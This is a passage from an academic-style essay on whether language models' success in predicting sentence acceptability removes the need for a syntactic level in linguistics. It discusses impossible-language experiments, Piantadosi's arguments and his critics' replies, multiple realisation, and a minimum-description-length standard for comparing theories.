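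Models much larger than GPT-2 learn the altered languages more easily. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how much each alteration raised perplexity over the matching control.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
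| Fixed reordering for each length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Every other word, then the rest | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Verb ending moved four words | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| Reversed after a random point | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely less on syntax and more on meaning, and so can master a language whatever its word order. The results suggest that the disadvantage of reversal and counting nearly disappears. But the larger models had already trained on trillions of words or word parts of ordinary text before they saw any altered English, so they could use their knowledge of English and learn only the alteration. A child learning a language with counting rules would have no such help. Testing whether size itself removes the disadvantage would require training large models on the altered languages from the start.

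### What counts as impossible

These studies use different standards for what counts as an impossible language. Kallini and colleagues give examples rather than a definition, and rank them on a scale from random order to counting rules. Leivada and colleagues call that ranking arbitrary because nothing measures how far apart the examples are. Yang and colleagues define an impossible language as one that people could neither acquire nor produce. Ziv and colleagues require it to violate an innate bias specific to language, above all the bias towards hierarchical structure. Full reversal is a doubtful case by that standard. Ziv and colleagues count it as impossible because it disrupts the relation between pronouns and the phrases they refer to, but it keeps every phrase intact, so a model could learn reversed text easily and still favour hierarchical rules.

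The closer an altered language is to real ones, the smaller and less consistent the differences in how well models learn them. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) tested languages that are merely implausible, because they break a correlation that most languages follow. One version of English kept the verb before its object but put prepositions after their nouns. Xu and colleagues made five such changes to English and the corresponding changes to Japanese, which normally puts verbs after their objects and postpositions after their nouns.

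By the end of training, only one of the ten altered languages had a significantly higher perplexity than the original. But when models had to choose between the correct and incorrect order in a pair of sentences, those trained on real English or Japanese were more accurate over the course of training in all ten comparisons. Errors in the automatic rearrangement may explain some of this difference, since noisier text is harder to learn.

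Yang and colleagues found a similar split when they rearranged only noun phrases. Every fixed order lowered perplexity, whether it was the normal English order or one that no known language uses, such as "books three the interesting". This happened because the researchers had removed exceptions like "a beautiful five days", which made the text more regular. But models trained on the unattested orders were worse than models trained on real languages at choosing the right order for their own language. Perplexity averages over every word in a text, so it can miss a difficulty with one rule.

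### What the results mean for autonomy

If models learned all these languages equally well, a general ability to learn from text could not explain why some grammars never occur. A syntactic restriction, such as a requirement that rules refer to phrases and never count words, could explain these gaps. This would support explanatory independence only if history and communication could not also explain them. Its defenders would need evidence that people fail to learn the missing patterns, but Culbertson and Adger's experiment shows only a preference.

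If models learn real languages more easily, the case for a syntactic explanation weakens. Xu and colleagues point out that transformers also work well on images and proteins, so if they learn common word orders more easily, the cause is probably not a bias specific to language. People might favor those orders for equally general reasons. But the word-order correlations involve verbs, objects and prepositions, so linguists would still need syntactic categories to state what the general bias explains.

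The strongest support for Adger's complaint comes from another kind of experiment, in which networks trained on speech to children formed questions by a rule based on word order rather than sentence structure. Those networks were small, and larger ones trained on more text may do better. None of the main studies of altered languages trained a model on Adger's own example, a version of English in which verbs agree with the nearest noun, although their method would make this easy to test.

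Irreducibility does not depend on any of this, because even an impossible language has grammatical and ungrammatical strings. In the version of English with the counting rule, "He clean his very messy room S" is correct and "He clean his very messy S room" is a mistake. Both would mean the same thing, and a correct sentence about a yak could still be less probable than a common sentence with its S in the wrong place. Even if a model learned this language perfectly, its probabilities would be no better as a definition of "grammatical" than they are for English.

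## Whether predictive success removes the need for a syntactic level

Someone can accept that no probability defines "grammatical" and still doubt that linguists need the word. Chemists never defined phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released, in terms of oxygen. They stopped mentioning it once they had a better account of burning. An argument of the same kind against syntax has three premises and a conclusion:

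1. Language models predict which sentences people find acceptable.
2. Nobody built syntactic categories into these models.
3. If a model predicts something successfully, an explanation of it can leave out whatever the model does without.
4. So an explanation of acceptability can leave out syntax.

This eliminative argument attacks explanatory independence. If it works, syntax could be irreducible and still be of no use to anyone.

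In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi comes close to making this argument. He calls language models "genuine theories of language", and says that predicting syntactic material does not require assuming an autonomous syntax and that the assumption "may well hinder it". But he doesn't accept the conclusion as stated. He argues mainly against innate grammar, and he thinks that trained models do represent syntactic structure.

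The premise that models predict acceptability is largely true, as Jang and colleagues showed. Piantadosi adds that a version of GPT-2 scored nearly 90% on the SyntaxGym tests, while supporters of Chomsky's current theory had apparently not entered a grammar. The other two premises are much weaker.

### Categories supplied and categories learned

GPT-2's designers did not give it categories such as noun, subject and clause, but it could have learned them in training, just as children learn that "scissors" takes a plural verb. The argument works only if the trained model does without such categories. The experiments on models' activations suggest that networks do learn them, since a small set of components handles agreement across different constructions. Piantadosi also cites evidence that some models' internal states resemble linguists' tree diagrams, and that more tree-like models tend to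 generalise better.

In early 2023, Piantadosi asked ChatGPT for ten sentences like "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It produced "Purple fluffy clouds dream wildly", "Black shiny kangaroos hop playfully" and eight others, all with two adjectives, a plural noun, a verb and an adverb. One critic, Milway, objected that the words still made sense together, since a kangaroo could be shiny. Piantadosi replied that the model had copied the form, which is what matters here. Ten sentences modelled on a famous example are slight evidence, but any support they give is for keeping a syntactic level, because describing what they have in common requires mentioning adjectives, nouns, verbs and adverbs.

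Even the claim that nobody supplied the categories needs two qualifications. Cristiano Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, points out that developers train chatbots further on examples they rarely disclose. If these include linguists' judgments, the developers have taught the system part of what it is supposed to have learned unaided. A network's design can also favour some patterns without having categories built in. Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, cites Marco Baroni's point that the mathematical structure of these networks makes some generalisations easier to learn than others.

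Piantadosi bases his case against autonomy on the lack of a separate component for syntax in language models. A model represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects both its meaning and how it combines with other words. The generative linguist Gillian Ramchand (2025), in *Is it the end of Generative linguistics as we know it?*, replies that nobody can yet inspect a trained model reliably enough to say that syntax and meaning are inseparable in it. She also points out that Piantadosi separates them himself when he argues that models learn syntax from fairly little text and need the rest of their training text for meaning and knowledge of the world.

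A network can store two kinds of information in the same activations without one affecting the other. A better test of whether they interact is to change the activations and measure the effect on the network's predictions. In one such experiment, the expectation of a gap transferred less well between sentences about people and sentences about things than between sentences of the same kind. This is some evidence that syntax isn't self-contained in a network, but it doesn't remove the need to mention gaps.

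Ramchand thinks that language models support Chomsky here. She says that most semanticists take meaning to be the relation between words and the world, which is what Chomsky most wanted to keep out of syntax. Models trained only on text learn syntax without any access to that relation. Her point is sound for meaning in this sense. But the words that occur around a word also reveal a good deal about what it means, so the models still had information about meaning when they learned syntax.

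### Prediction and explanation

In a 2012 interview that Piantadosi quotes, Chomsky imagined replacing a physics department with a computer that analyses endless videotapes of what happens outside the window. He said the computer might predict the next event better than any physicist, but it would not give the kind of understanding that science aims at.

Piantadosi answers that fitting a model to data can be a way of comparing theories. Suppose that physicists do not know whether gravity weakens in proportion to distance, *r*, or to its square. They can write one equation that covers both possibilities:

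$$F(r, \alpha) = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{r} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \frac{1}{r^2}$$

At a distance of 1, the force is 1 whatever the value of α. At a distance of 2, it is 1/2 if α is 1, and 1/4 if α is 0. If the physicists measure 1/4, then α is 0 and the inverse-square law is right. Piantadosi holds that training a language model also uses data to choose among theories, but with billions of parameters and a vast space of possible theories.

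Ramchand accepts the example but not the comparison. The physicists wrote both laws into the equation, so they know what each value of α means. A neural network can approximate any computable function, but its parameters come without an interpretation, so it could give the right force for every distance without anyone being able to work out its equation. Futrell and Mahowald describe a similar objection that compares networks to epicycles, the circles upon circles that Ptolemy used to predict how the planets move around the Earth. Enough epicycles can fit any path, so a good fit doesn't explain why the planets move as they do.

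The comparison with epicycles is too harsh. As Piantadosi says, a simple three-layer network can also approximate any function in principle, but it predicts text badly. The success of transformers is therefore evidence about what sort of learner can acquire a language from text, though it doesn't explain why English speakers reject "The keys to the cabinet is on the table".

He also denies that a scientific explanation has to be simple enough for people to grasp. The price of a share on a given day may have no simple explanation, and he suggests that language "might just be like that". Some of it may be, such as which verbs allow two objects, but agreement follows a simple rule: a verb agrees with the head of its subject. This implies that in "the keys to the cabinet", changing "keys" to "key" will change the verb, while changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" will not. A good model predicts both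 results, but without the rule they are separate facts.

A thought experiment by the linguist Stefan Müller (2025), in *Large Language Models*, shows why an explanation should not omit something just because a successful model works without it. A perfect artificial copy of someone's brain would judge sentences exactly as the original does, but Müller says it would be a masterpiece of engineering, not a theory of language. Its builders could make it without knowing any grammar. If that were enough to show that syntax is dispensable, syntax would be dispensable even if the original brain were full of syntactic rules.

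Piantadosi's critics disagree about what language models are, if not good theories. Katzir, who objects that the models do not distinguish likelihood from correctness, called them poor theories of human linguistic cognition in 2023. According to Chesi, Katzir asked ChatGPT to paraphrase centre-embedded sentences like "A mouse that a cat that a dog bit chased ran away", and some versions failed to identify who had chased whom. Chesi thinks this is the right kind of test because only the correct structure gives the correct answer, but he adds that people must take the same test, which many of them would also fail.

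Danny Fox and Katzir went further in 2024. In a passage quoted by Müller, they argue that models cannot count as a scientific theory because the models miss basic properties of human language. These include the difference between competence and performance, the grouping of words into constituents, and entailment, the relation between a sentence and what must be true if the sentence is true. Müller replies that many construction grammarians reject the distinction between competence and performance, and that some grammars link individual words instead of grouping them, yet these approaches are still theories, even if they are wrong. He also denies that models are theories, but his reason is that a theory contains statements about its subject and a trained network does not.

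Müller's objection weakens the eliminative argument more than Fox and Katzir's does. Better models may capture whatever facts current ones miss. But if a network contains no claims about language, better prediction will not make it an explanation, although researchers might still extract one from it.

### One pattern in different mechanisms

Philosophers speak of multiple realisation when different mechanisms produce the same higher-level pattern. An abacus and a pocket calculator both add, one with sliding beads and the other with electronic switches. Both give the same total for 38 + 7 as for 7 + 38 because the order of the numbers makes no difference to a sum. Someone who could predict the movement of every bead, but had no concept of addition, would not know what the abacus had in common with the calculator. The mechanisms matter when the devices fail, for example when an abacus has too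 few rods for a large number or a calculator's battery runs out.

Agreement may be a pattern of this kind. People, LSTMs and transformers must compute it in different ways, and in Pythia-1b one attention head took over from another during training while accuracy stayed roughly constant. The agreement rule describes what all these systems do when they get the verb right. Futrell and Mahowald rely on this idea when they argue that researchers can infer a formal structure from enough behavioural data, whether the system is a brain or a network. Linguists have always studied speakers this way, without being able to inspect their brains.

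Multiple realisation explains how a system could have a syntactic level even if its mechanism has no obvious syntactic parts, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular system has one. The syntactic pattern has to fit the system's behaviour well enough to be worth stating, and the English agreement rule described BERT's behaviour poorly on nonsense sentences with attractors.

The existence of a higher level also does not justify linguists in ignoring the lower ones. David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels of explanation: what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and how the brain or machine carries that procedure out. Generative linguists usually place grammar at the first level. Ramchand, who is one of them, complains that they have used this to avoid the other two, although Marr worked on all three. A grammar with no link to processing makes no predictions about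 reading times or brain activity, so its supporters cannot show that it explains more than a rival that accounts for the same sentences.

Chesi makes a similar point about efficiency. Wheels move things along a road better than legs do, but a theory of wheels will not explain how people climb stairs. Likewise, a network that predicts text better than any person could is not necessarily a good guide to how people speak.

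### Does learned syntax vindicate Chomsky?

Language models may succeed partly because they learn syntactic structure, which Ramchand takes as a vindication of Chomsky. The networks could use any information that helped them predict the next word, and they ended up sorting words into classes and building structure with them. She argues that they would not have needed to do this if general statistical relations between words had been enough.

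Piantadosi calls this outcome emergence. Traders who each follow simple rules can together produce booms and crashes that nobody would have foreseen from the rules. He argues that a network that learns to predict text similarly develops hierarchical structure and something like grammatical constraints, so linguists need not assume that these are innate.

The two descriptions are compatible because Piantadosi's is about where the structure comes from and Ramchand's is about what good prediction requires. Similarly, an economic boom results from millions of separate trades, but an economist may still have to mention the boom to explain why employment rose. If prediction is enough to learn syntax, the case for innate syntax is weaker, but the syntactic level remains. Syntax would be dispensable only if someone could restate its generalisations without syntactic terms, and discovering how a network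 learned them does not do that.

Even clear proof that a syntactic level is needed would not show which theory of it is right. Piantadosi expects that whatever computations models use for pronouns or questions have a form no linguist has written down. His best example is the question corresponding to "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain". Generative linguists have long asked how children know which "is" to move to the front. Piantadosi replies that this is a puzzle only for those who think speakers derive questions from statements, and he doubts that ChatGPT, which formed the question correctly, does so.

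If he is right, linguists can do without one transformation. They still need syntax, because however the "is" at the front of the question got there, it belongs to the main clause and not to the clause about repairs. Several generative theories already do without transformations. According to Müller, psycholinguists had shown by 1974 that transformations were an implausible description of how people process sentences, so language models weren't needed to establish this.

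The argument for vindication has a weakness too. Müller observes that researchers found grammatical dependencies inside networks because they already had the concept, which Lucien Tesnière developed in the first half of the twentieth century. This supports his view that understanding a network requires linguistic theory. But it also means that researchers mostly find the kinds of structure they look for. If a network organised part of English in a way that no linguist had thought of, researchers could easily miss it.

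A defender of syntax also can't argue both that language models learned too little syntax to count and that their success confirms it, without saying which parts of syntax the models learned. If models have no constituents, as Fox and Katzir hold, then their success can't show that good prediction requires constituents.

### The debate about generative linguistics

Much of the argument since 2023 has been about the future of a research tradition, not whether syntax exists. Chesi called Piantadosi's dismissal of Chomsky's approach "ruthless, but generative linguists deserve it". Chesi was criticising Minimalism, the theory Chomsky has developed since the 1990s to build all sentence structure with very few operations. The main one, Merge, combines two items into a unit. Without restrictions, it can join "Alice" to "Bill" and then add "scolds", which gives "scolds Alice Bill". The theory therefore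 needs explicit restrictions, but Chesi finds that linguists usually formalise only fragments of it, that the fragments often contradict each other, and that nobody tests them all on a shared set of sentences.

Miriam Butt (2025), in *LLMs and syntactic theory*, agrees with much of this but says it applies only to Minimalism. She works in Lexical Functional Grammar, a generative theory whose founders designed it to run on computers. It represents relations such as subject and object directly, and its users long ago added probabilities to its rules. In 2008 Microsoft paid an estimated $100 million for a company that used the theory's English grammar. Butt thinks language models have essentially solved the problem of predicting where words occur, but not the problem of how people do it.

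She recommends combining the two approaches. One of her examples is a system built by Aikaterini-Lida Kalouli around 2020 to determine whether one sentence follows from another. It used rule-based parsers for the logic and a neural network for the meanings of words, and it outperformed the best systems of the time. The example shows that a system can take word meanings from a neural network and still use explicit structure, but it no longer shows that hybrids perform better, because language models have improved so much since then.

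Onea, Kobayashi and Wurmbrand (2025), in *No*, hold that models are useful tools for linguists but cannot be compared to linguistic theories. Wiltschko (2025), in *Generative Interactions*, objects that Chesi takes too narrow a view of a tradition that also guides research on how languages vary and how people use language to interact. Chesi (2025), in *A conclusive remark on linguistic theorizing and language modeling*, replies that he described three extreme positions (computational, theoretical and experimental) without endorsing any of them.

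The reply most relevant to eliminating the syntactic level is *Some remarks on goals and achievements of theoretical linguistics* by Haspelmath (2025), an opponent of Chomsky. Haspelmath doubts that Chomskyan linguistics will continue as before and says that its claims about innate knowledge have found no support, but counts its "mid-level generalizations" as its key contributions. Piantadosi similarly says that islands "do not go away because of large language models" and still need an explanation. Both would give up innate grammar but keep the patterns that syntacticians discovered.

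Hao thinks neither side can win by argument, because they mean different things by linguistic knowledge. Generative linguists ask whether a sentence is well formed, while researchers who study models ask which of two sentences is more probable. Hao attributes the apparent decline of generative linguistics to its narrow social ambitions, whereas language models became useful to many people outside the field. This may explain why Piantadosi's paper appeared just after ChatGPT and not in 2019. Hao's account doesn't make it impossible to settle whether a syntactic level is needed, because the two sides still make claims about many of the same sentences.

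Futrell and Mahowald take a middle position between the view that neural networks matter no more to linguistics than submarines do to the study of fish and the view that networks have made linguistic theory obsolete. They propose to use language models as biologists use laboratory animals, to test ideas about learning and processing. They argue that abandoning linguistic theory would discard hard-won discoveries and leave no clear way to ask why human languages are as they are.

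For example, in an experiment by Kanishka Misra and Mahowald, which Müller describes, models did better than chance on unusual phrases like "a beautiful five days", provided that their training text contained certain other constructions. Researchers can't control what children hear the way they can control training text. But to decide which sentences to remove from the text, they need a syntactic description of the constructions, so this use of models relies on the syntactic level that the eliminative argument would remove.

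### What a real elimination would require

Chesi proposes a standard by which syntax could lose. The better theory is the one that covers more data with fewer instructions. He connects this with minimum description length, a method that adds the length of a theory to the length of whatever one must still write down to recover the data:

$$\text{total length} = L(\text{theory}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{theory})$$

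Suppose a simplified language has 1,000 nouns and 500 verbs, each with a singular and a plural form. That makes 2,000 noun forms and 1,000 verb forms, and a list of the noun-verb pairs that agree in number has 1 million entries. A syntactic account marks each of the 3,000 forms as singular or plural and adds one rule, that a verb agrees with its subject in number.

To eliminate syntax in this case, someone would need an account that does better without syntactic notions. They might replace the singular and plural marks on nouns with a count of the objects the noun refers to, plus a list of exceptions like "scissors" and "furniture". This could shorten the account if the list were short. But they would also have to replace "subject" with something like "the most prominent participant", and that substitute would have to pick out the right noun in every sentence.

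A trained network does not meet this standard. Chesi's explicit grammar, including an English dictionary, takes up 177 kilobytes, while GPT-3 takes up about 350 gigabytes, roughly two million times as much. He warns against concluding that the grammar is better, because GPT-3 covers far more. It predicts graded judgments and reading times, and it contains a great deal of world knowledge. He suggests comparing the grammar only with the parameters that encode sentence structure. That comparison would be fair, but if researchers could isolate those parameters, they would be comparing one account of syntax with another.

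The program that trains a network looks like a better candidate for a theory. Ben Ambridge and Liam Blything, whom Müller quotes, argue that a model's code is a theory of how people acquire patterns of verb use. The code runs to thousands of lines and need not mention a single noun. Müller objects that we know what the code does but not what the trained network does. The same program will learn Japanese from Japanese text, so it can't by itself explain why English speakers reject any particular sentence. Adding the training text to the theory makes it very long. One can reply that the text is part of the learner's environment, not part of the theory. But the theory then explains how someone comes to know English, and linguists still have to describe what that person knows.

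Neither side has published the terms on which it would surrender, but their arguments imply some.

| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Syntactic generalisations explain facts that nothing else explains | A shorter account with no syntactic notions covers the same contrasts and predicts new ones equally well |
| Models predict well because they have learned syntax | Experiments on their activations show that the best models rely only on separate habits tied to particular words |
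| Learning to predict text is enough to acquire a grammar | Networks of many designs, trained on as much language as a child hears, keep failing on contrasts that children master |
| Linguists gain nothing from explicit rules | An explicit grammar matches the models on a shared test and is far smaller |

Piantadosi has predicted that minor changes to the networks' design will let them learn from small amounts of text. Chesi reports that the winning model in a 2023 contest chose correctly in about 85% of BLiMP's pairs after training on 100 million words or word parts, and in about 80% after training on 10 million. But the model had gone through the larger text about 450 times, which no child does.

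Chesi would also set aside any fact that makes every available theory longer without yielding a new generalisation, so that nobody can win just by listing exceptions. One of the contrasts he would include challenges self-containedness. English speakers can say "I saw a very good picture yesterday of the museum", but "I saw the best picture yesterday of the museum" sounds worse. On one analysis, the difference depends on how listeners interpret "a" and "the", but standard Minimalism does not let that part of interpretation affect word order.

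An opponent of syntax could try a simpler explanation, that listeners need "of the museum" immediately to know which pictures the best one is being compared with. That explanation would also have to predict when speakers can postpone other phrases, without a growing list of exceptions. Chesi knew of no test of Minimalist grammars or language models on this contrast.
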